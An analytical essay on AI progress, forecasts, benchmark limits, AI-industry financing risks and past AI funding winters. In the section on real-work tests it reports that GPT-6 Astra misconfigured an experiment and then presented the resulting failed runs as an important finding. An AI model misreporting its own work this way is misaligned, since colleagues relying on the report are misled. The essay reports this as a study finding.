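- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
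- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest", which are probably bolder than most. Some verdicts are also debatable. *AI 2027* predicted, much as Altman did, that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage "fairly accurate". People who agree about what the agents of 2025 could do may still disagree about whether those agents had joined the workforce.

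Todd describes the leaders as only a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who heard them promise something in six months should have expected it in six to eighteen. This description is generous, because eighteen months is three times as long as promised, a large error for someone who planned a factory or a budget around the earlier date.

### The same result, early and late

Whether AI progress looks early, on time or late depends on whose forecast it is compared with. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a forecasting survey that Epoch AI later analysed. They were recruited mainly on social media and through a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Months later Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, was still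 predicting only 32% for the end of 2026. The 2025 results in mathematics therefore astonished people who had relied on the panel's forecasts, but not those who had relied on the enthusiasts'.

The enthusiasts overestimated some measures and underestimated others. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best system reached 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. However, they underestimated the leading developers' revenue by nearly half. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

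The published *AI 2027* chart of future time horizons mistakenly showed faster growth than the underlying model had predicted. METR's results in early 2026 showed progress at 0.66 times the pace in that chart, but 1.04 times the pace in the corrected version.

Todd is right that most forecasters were too cautious, but the first step of the argument for a collapse still stands. That step depends on what the people paying for AI expect, and they probably pay more attention to company leaders than to superforecasters. In an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI discussed in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, complained of "over-prediction" in the industry. He thought the need to raise money had led AI companies to make unrealistic promises. If he was right, optimism was greatest where it could do the most financial damage. An investor who believed Musk's date could be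 disappointed by the same progress that made Todd's forecasts look too cautious.

### Three reports of a plateau

People have announced the end of rapid AI progress several times since Piekniewski did so in 2018. The three best-known claims each started from a real observation.

In March 2022 Marcus argued in an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were observations that might not continue to hold. He also cited work at Google suggesting that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. GPT-3 and competing models did often make things up, and nobody had found a dependable remedy.

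OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 scored 86% on a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 70% for the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 still stated falsehoods with confidence. Marcus had identified this fault and scaling did not cure it, so he could mark many of his points "still true" in 2024. But a technology can keep a serious fault while improving in most other ways, so the fault was poor evidence that progress was about to stop.

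The reports of late 2024 concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In November, journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Similar stories appeared about Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

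Diminishing returns of this kind should not have surprised anyone who knew the scaling laws. Under the 2020 formula, ten times as much computing power lowers a model's loss by about 11%, so a very expensive training run could go to plan and still produce a model that disappoints users. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a muted reception. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had since done a substantially larger training run, though they were very unsure because companies keep these figures secret.

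Progress continued because developers had found another way to use computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training program adjusts it according to whether it reached the right answer. Developers used this to train models that work through a problem at length before answering. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports about Orion, OpenAI announced such a model, o3. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. The journalists seem to have been right about pretraining at the time, but readers who concluded that AI as a whole had stalled were proved wrong within two months.

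Reinforcement learning scores thousands of words of reasoning by one result, so it may reward bad steps that happened to lead to a correct answer. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw" and thought that reaching human-level ability would take several more advances in method. The technique is also easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the fields where forecasters have underestimated AI most.

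GPT-5, released in August 2025, caused the third alarm. Altman had compared using it to having a PhD-level expert on hand for any subject. Many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had, and some disliked its manner so much that OpenAI restored an older model within days. Marcus called it overhyped, and other writers asked whether AI had stopped improving.

Much of the disappointment came from the name. People remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and expected another like it, but OpenAI had already released several improvements under other names, so GPT-5 had to stand out against o3, which was less than four months old. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, up from roughly an hour and a half for o3, a normal gain for so short a period. GPT-5's 80% horizon was roughly half an hour, and by April 2026 the best system had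 reached three hours on that measure. On FrontierMath, AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later.

A fifth warning could be right even though the previous four, counting the one in 2018, were wrong. If progress does level off, the correct warning will probably sound much like the earlier ones. But each time, people drew a conclusion about the whole field from a single fault, training method or product. To support that conclusion, they needed to show that improvement had slowed across many kinds of task and for several developers, over more than a few months.

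### Benchmarks and useful work

The more serious objection to Todd is that tests exaggerate how useful AI is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics do. Epoch AI thought its own survey largely supported this, except that revenue grew faster than even the optimists had expected.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why test scores may mislead. Designers often set a test's difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by what people can do, and they prefer questions that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models for particular tests.

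To avoid these problems, the research group gave AI systems tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The systems had to find the relevant background information and use the necessary software. Staff then judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work, using a list of requirements for each task. In October 2026, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

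That is less useful than it sounds, because the group would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set too short a limit on their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague who believed the report would have been worse off than with no report. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the group's style to follow, but it designed a chart too cluttered to read easily.

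Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2, although their index scores are almost equal. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

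The 17-point difference is the best evidence here that two systems with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently when given a job to do. However, the tasks come from one small organisation and involve more research and judgement than most office work.

Models score low on other tests of realistic work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models must complete office projects using thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

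Scores like this can rise suddenly after a small improvement in reliability, because a single fault is enough to fail a task. If a job has 20 requirements and a system meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will do the whole job properly only 36% of the time. Raising its reliability on each requirement to 99% more than doubles that success rate, to 82%.

Useful ability has been growing quickly from a low level. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5. That is about six times the original best score and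 nearly twice that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

The objection therefore explains why people can be impressed by AI and still find few uses for it, but it does not support the claim that AI has stalled. Scores on tests of finished work started much lower than scores on mathematics tests, but they are rising too.

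### AI in December 2026

The best AI systems are now better than almost any person at many problems with checkable answers. They can solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, a test on which the best score two years ago was 2%, and they solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. They write and repair software well enough to finish many tasks that take a skilled programmer hours.

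Some of this ability is available to anyone. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Progress has not slowed on the broadest measures. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. That score was above the projected trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra.

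The systems are still poor substitutes for an experienced employee. They handle vague instructions and long projects badly, miss important points in large sets of documents, and often fail to notice their own mistakes. Managers can rely on them for a growing number of separate tasks but usually need someone to check the results, even when the systems score well on FrontierMath.

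## The argument that the technology can succeed and investors still lose

Even if Todd is right that AI has beaten most forecasts, investors can still lose money on it, because a company can grow very fast and earn too little to justify the price they paid for its shares.

### A company that quadruples and loses half its value

Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year, and investors expect that to double every year for three years, reaching $80 billion. They think it will then sell for five times its revenue, or $400 billion. If they want a return of 10% a year, they will pay about $300 billion for it today.

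Revenue actually grows by 60% a year, reaching $41 billion after three years. That is about four times the starting figure, and very few companies have ever grown so fast. At five times revenue, the company is worth $205 billion, roughly half of what investors were counting on and 32% less than they paid. Their loss will probably be larger, because buyers usually pay a lower multiple for slower growth. At four times revenue, the loss is 45%.

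Most of the loss can come early. After one year, revenue is $16 billion instead of $20 billion. If investors then decide that growth will stay at 60%, the same arithmetic gives a value of $169 billion, which means the shares have fallen 44% in a year when sales rose 60%.

Fixed costs could bankrupt the company instead of only disappointing its shareholders. If managers had also expected $80 billion and signed contracts for $50 billion of computing in the third year, the company would owe $9 billion more than its entire revenue.

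The data firm PitchBook (2026) made a similar calculation for Anthropic and found that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI developer are mainly computing. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's margin at about 44%, but calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's value by 70% to 81%.

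Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 50% to 65% a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026 to reach PitchBook's range. In November the stock market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. If the revenue it needs rises in proportion to the price, revenue would have to grow by roughly 75% to 90% a year.

### Railways in the 1840s, telecoms around 2000

British railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Between 1844 and 1847, Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new line. Companies built about two-thirds of it, and in 1847 railway investment came to nearly 7% of national income. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

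Passengers kept using Britain's railways, and railway revenue roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850. But the network grew about two and a half times, so revenue per mile fell. Many shareholders had paid only a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it, so they had to keep putting money into shares that were already falling. The boom left Britain with some 6,000 miles of railway, including main lines that trains still use.

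American telecoms companies repeated the experience a century and a half later. In the five years after a 1996 law opened their industry to more competition, they invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed and much of it spent on fibre-optic cable. People at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's research laboratory found that it was doubling about once a year. That was still extraordinary growth, but the companies had built for much faster growth.

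In July 2002 the head of the US telecoms regulator told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and 500,000 jobs in two years. WorldCom, which had committed a huge accounting fraud, had just filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Global Crossing, an operator of undersea cables, listed $22 billion of assets when it failed, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million. The cables remained in place, and later owners could sell bandwidth cheaply because they had paid very little for them.

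In both cases demand grew fast, but supply grew faster, and the people who had paid for the supply lost money. The comparison with AI is serious. The US Federal Reserve thinks data-centre investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom of the 1990s, according to Fan Zhijing of the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). It also sees an important difference, since the largest AI investors had strong cash flows and, until 2026, needed to borrow less than the telecoms companies did.

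### Spending and borrowing at the hyperscalers

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, now spend most of their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) on data centres and the chips inside them. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) uses figures from their October earnings reports to put the combined 2026 plans of four of them at more than $740 billion. That is a little over 2% of American output, well below the railways' 7%. The table compares these plans with free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure.

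| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over the latest 12 months |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion (the rest of the total) | +$18.6 billion in the third quarter |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |

A year earlier, Amazon's figure was a positive $14.8 billion. Microsoft's stayed positive partly because it could not get data centres built as quickly as planned. The bond investor PIMCO estimates that capital expenditure will take about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023.

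These companies still report large profits, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect it to last. A company that pays $60 billion for chips expected to last six years spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year, so its reported profit can stay high for several years after the cash is gone.

The four companies and Oracle have filled the gap with debt, borrowing $326 billion in 2026 by the time Global Rift published on 1 December, triple the total for 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies of all kinds had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Such borrowing rose from less than 6% of new debt from financially strong companies outside the financial sector in 2023 to about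 31% in 2026.

The Federal Reserve also counted commitments that companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin. They have also made at least $2 trillion of other commitments, which are of two kinds. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of computing or electricity even if it uses less. Under a residual value guarantee, a company promises to make up the difference if a building or a batch of chips is later worth less than an agreed sum.

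The $3 trillion total is the most the companies could have to pay over many years, with no discount for later payments. The Federal Reserve describes it as "not directly comparable" with debt. If the chips keep their value, the guarantees will cost nothing. But the companies are most likely to have to pay when demand for AI is weak, which is also when they will have the least cash to spare.

### Revenue, losses and promises at Anthropic and OpenAI

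Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that people will pay for AI. It was about $400 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (2026). Yet Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue in that period.

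Most of that loss is a fair value charge, an accounting entry that involves no cash. Anthropic had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value. The lender can now exchange the loan for shares worth $3 billion, so the company records a $2 billion loss. This recorded loss grows as the company becomes more valuable. Existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company once the new shares are issued, but the charge doesn't affect the company's ability to pay its bills. In the first half of 2026, fair value charges made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss.

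The operating loss, which is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, was far smaller, at $693 million in the first half. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in that period. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over nine months, the operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33 billion. The trend is less reassuring, since revenue growth slowed in the third quarter as costs jumped, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

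Anthropic's contracts are a bigger risk than its losses so far. In September its draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments. By November its commitments for purchases and leases had reached $895.4 billion, not counting another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). More than $435 billion of the total cannot be canceled, according to newsletter writer Ed Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026), which cites the company's filing. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals 13 years of revenue. It has promised to pay roughly half of the total by 2030, or about $110 billion a year. Nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two customers.

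OpenAI has been losing much more on its operations. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Charges like Anthropic's raised the net loss to $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing and one of its owners. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it collected from all its customers, and investors covered the difference.

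OpenAI tripled its revenue to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 but still used up $3.7 billion of cash. It has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years. It expects no profit until 2029 or 2030, by which time it would need revenue of nearly $200 billion a year. HSBC analysts estimated that its plans would cost $207 billion more than the funding it had secured.

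### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips. The developer has more computing power and the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but the chipmaker has in effect exchanged chips for shares, and nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

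That can be a sensible trade. If the developer uses the chips to build a product that the public buys, outside money eventually repays everyone. But if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and its customer at once. Investors who see only the $10 billion of sales may also value the chipmaker as if independent customers had placed the orders.

Real arrangements use guarantees as well as shares. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. Nvidia has also agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, fails to sell before the end of 2032. Fan adds that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips their customers have pledged as security for loans.

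Microsoft's accounts give some idea of how much AI demand comes from companies in circular financing deals. By Zitron's figures, its AI revenue in the financial year to June 2026 was about $34 billion, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI. All its other AI customers paid about $10 billion, in a year when Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $115 billion. Some of the money OpenAI pays Microsoft comes from the public, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and some of them subscribe. But OpenAI's losses show that subscriptions cover only part of its costs. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

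### The share fall and the listing of November 2026

Technology shares were at record highs in early October. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October and lost more than 30% of their value, nearly $2 trillion, in the next six weeks. In the week of 16 November, companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange that lists most large technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices had partly recovered by 26 November.

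Anthropic went public in the middle of that week at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, so buyers at the offer price gained 17% and those who bought at the opening lost 13%. Worries about AI drove the main American share indexes to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Asian markets fell by as much as 4% the next morning.

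Neither event settles much. The seven-month low took shares back to their prices of the previous spring, when nobody thought AI had collapsed. Nvidia's fall was steeper, but its sales and its chief executive's private life were in the news, and we can't tell from the share price how much each mattered. The company was still worth $3.6 trillion. Anthropic's first day of trading shows that many people wanted to own its shares, as many had wanted railway shares in 1845.

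Private funding had already been falling. Minevich cites figures showing that worldwide investment in AI companies fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. A few very large deals can distort such totals, and Anthropic's listing later raised nearly as much as the third-quarter total.

### How stress could spread

A fall in AI shares would matter more if lenders lost money as well as shareholders, and in December 2025 the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, was already concerned that they would. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank cited forecasts that AI infrastructure might cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the funding coming from outside the industry, mostly as debt.

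A year later, the Bank of England was more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. It expects them to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. By its count, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators together are borrowing more than the British government.

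A lower forecast of AI revenue could be enough to cause financial stress. Share prices would fall, and investors who had bought with borrowed money would have to repay some of it. They might raise cash by selling other assets, including government bonds, which would push up borrowing costs for countries that have little to do with AI. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing during the November fall, and the Bank thinks this made prices move further, but the effect on other markets was small.

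Losses could also spread through contracts. If an AI developer could not pay a hyperscaler for computing it had ordered, the hyperscaler would still owe rent to the company that built the data centre, and that company would still owe its lenders. The hyperscaler's shareholders would bear the loss if it paid the rent, but the lenders would bear losses on any debt that its lease or guarantee did not cover. Lichtenberg reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies.

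Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said opaque financing can deepen a sell-off, partly because investors who can't tell who will bear a loss may refuse to lend to anyone who might. Market professionals seem to think the risk has increased. When the Federal Reserve asked 23 of them in September and October what threatened the financial system, 87% named AI, up from 50% in its May survey.

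The central banks warn about how much damage a disappointment could do, but none predicts a crash or estimates how likely a disappointment is. The Bank of England judges that the British financial system has been resilient, and the ECB considers European banks strong enough to absorb shocks.

### The bears' case and the bulls' case

Zitron makes the most detailed argument that investors will lose. He argues that the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to earn tens of billions in AI revenue. Much of that revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for over $1 trillion of the future income that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract. Neither developer earns enough now to meet its commitments. They need several more years of very fast growth or new investors. Otherwise, the hyperscalers will have built data centres for customers who can't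 pay. Zitron adds that outsiders don't know when most of the payments fall due, or how many of the contracts the parties can cancel.

This argument depends on the size and timing of the payments rather than on how good AI becomes. Its weakest part is the total of about $4.6 trillion, which Zitron reaches by adding the hyperscalers' commitments to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These commitments often overlap. If Anthropic promises to pay Google for a data centre and Google promises to pay the landlord, adding the two promises counts the same building twice.

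The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank in Washington, also regards AI as a bubble and welcomes its collapse. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), which republishes the centre's analysis, calls the November plunge in AI shares "a good beginning". The economic case for this view is that unneeded data centres take money, electricity and builders away from other uses, so if share prices are too high, an earlier fall wastes less. The Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates for households and governments around the world.

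Bulls reply that the revenue growth is real and unprecedented. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and at that speed a contract that looks reckless at signing can look modest by the time payment is due. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about 4% of its revenue, so revenue already almost covers the cost of serving customers and developing new models. The hyperscalers have other large, profitable businesses to support them, unlike most of the telecoms companies of 2000. And if Microsoft has spare cash because builders can't keep up with its plans, the immediate problem is a shortage of data centres rather than a surplus.

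Some also reply that Zitron has been wrong before. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's past claims and examined one in detail. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with the companies' later results.

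| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Growth in revenue, first half of 2026 | Growth in operating profit, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

The prediction was badly wrong. Luu also criticises Zitron for inferring Meta's decline from an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users when Meta's own figures showed no lasting fall. Luu thinks this is typical, and that Zitron's articles cite many numbers without connecting them into an argument.

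That is a good reason to check Zitron's claims, especially his claim that demand is weak, but not to dismiss the figures for commitments, most of which come from company filings and the Federal Reserve. Luu's figures also don't settle part of the current dispute, because operating profit reflects only a fraction of what the companies have recently spent on chips, and some of Microsoft's growth comes from OpenAI's payments, which made up about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter.

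### Growth, chip lifetimes and refinancing

The two sides mostly accept the same accounts but disagree about the next few years, above all about how fast revenue will grow. The table shows what Anthropic's revenue would be at three steady growth rates, starting from $68 billion a year.

| Growth per year | Revenue in the fourth year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $141 billion | $438 billion |
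| 50% | $344 billion | $829 billion |
| 80% | $714 billion | $1,453 billion |

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $450 billion by 2030. If its revenue grew 20% a year, which most companies would envy, that spending would take all of its revenue and leave nothing for salaries. At 50% growth it could pay comfortably, but its revenue would only just reach the minimum that PitchBook thought necessary for a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation is little more than half of what the stock market paid in November, so new shareholders could lose heavily even if the company succeeded. To avoid that, they need growth closer to 80%.

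Bulls can point out that 80% growth would be a sharp slowdown from the past year. Bears can answer that adding $300 billion of revenue is much harder than adding $15 billion, and that cheap, freely downloadable models may force prices down. Past growth can't settle this, because no company has grown this fast from this size before.

The disagreement about chips is over how long they will earn money. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. If they last six years, they earn $180 billion, a good return. If better chips make them obsolete after three, they earn $90 billion and the company loses money. The company's reported profit also depends on how many years it spreads the purchase cost over. Over six years, the cost is $16.7 billion a year and the company reports an annual profit of $13.3 billion. Over three, the cost is $33.3 billion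 a year and it reports an annual loss of $3.3 billion.

The companies disagree about how long their servers will last. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. Rapid progress can hurt investors because each improvement in chips makes existing ones less valuable. Older chips can still be profitable while computing power is scarce, and optimistic investors expect it to stay scarce. If they are wrong, a bust would leave less behind than earlier ones did. Railways and fibre-optic cable lasted for decades, but in an abandoned data centre only the building and power supply would keep their value for long.

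Companies that build data centres with borrowed money often have to refinance, or take out a new loan to repay the old one, before the buildings have paid for themselves. They therefore depend on what lenders think at that moment. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, the annual return a new buyer would get, passed 16%. Lenders normally demand that much only from companies they think may fail. A company that owes $10 billion at 9% pays $900 million a year in interest. If it has to refinance at 16%, it pays $1.6 billion. A company with $1.2 billion a year to cover interest could afford the old loan but would become insolvent under the new one, even if it kept all its customers.

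Bulls expect the strongest companies to keep borrowing cheaply, as they have so far. Bears worry about the weaker ones as interest rates rise around the world. Global Rift expects these views to be tested in 2027 and 2028, when large loans and computing contracts come due together and the cost of the chips bought in 2026 reduces reported profits. Minevich, who is optimistic about AI itself, expects a wave of distressed and underused data centres between 2028 and 2031.

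## Does disappointment cut off the money?

People who forecast an AI winter usually point to history, most often to three episodes: American machine translation in the 1960s, British AI research in the 1970s, and the expert systems business of the 1980s. Each time, AI fell well short of its promises and funders withdrew. But the funders also had other reasons to withdraw, and most of those did not apply in 2018.

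### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using six rules and a 250-word dictionary. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might be translating several languages in important fields, according to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954).

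The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for much of the research that followed. In 1964 their joint coordinating group set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to judge the results. It reported in 1966 that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) summarises the committee's evidence. One Air Force division took 109 days to deliver a machine-translated document, while outside translators took at least 65 days. The division's time went mainly on correcting and preparing the output. Uncorrected output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. The committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

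The committee also found that the government had little need for the technology. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. No government translator posts were vacant. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need, so poor performance was only part of its case against the technology.

The committee calculated that the agencies had spent $20 million in ten years. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research was nearer $12 million to $13 million, or a little over $1 million a year. Funders had already begun to withdraw before the committee reported, and the report made that withdrawal last. Several projects had ended by then, and Georgetown, where the promise began, had received nothing since 1963. Winfred Lehmann, who worked on machine translation at the University of Texas, remembers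 an abrupt end to the funding, though his own project lasted until 1975. Lehmann says in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

### British AI after 1973

The Science Research Council was the main sponsor of Britain's most important AI group, at Edinburgh. By 1973 the group had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Some researchers expected far more. Scientists wrote to James Lighthill, the mathematician the council had asked to review the field, about all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

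Lighthill, who was not an AI specialist, spent two months on his survey. The council published it with replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little value in building general-purpose robots to connect the two. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows much faster than the problem does. Ten objects have 3.6 million possible orders, and twelve have 479 million. A program that tries every order needs a computer 132 times as fast to handle two more objects in the same time.

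Historians disagree about how much disappointment had to do with the review. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council was worried about poor results. Jim Howe, who later headed the Edinburgh department, blames feuding among its senior staff, which the council had heard about (Howe, 2007, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*). Agar (2020, *What is science for*) argues from Lighthill's papers that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from the laboratory of Donald Michie, the group's founder. If Haigh is right, the disappointment was real, but it also gave the council a reason for a cut it already wanted to make.

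The loss is easier to measure in staff than in money. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). Lack of money was only one cause, since the university had moved Michie into a separate unit in 1974 and two leading researchers left for the computer science department in 1979. The department grew to fifteen academic staff after 1983, when the government's Alvey programme began funding AI again. While funding was scarce, the department still produced Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's national computing project.

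### Expert systems and Lisp machines

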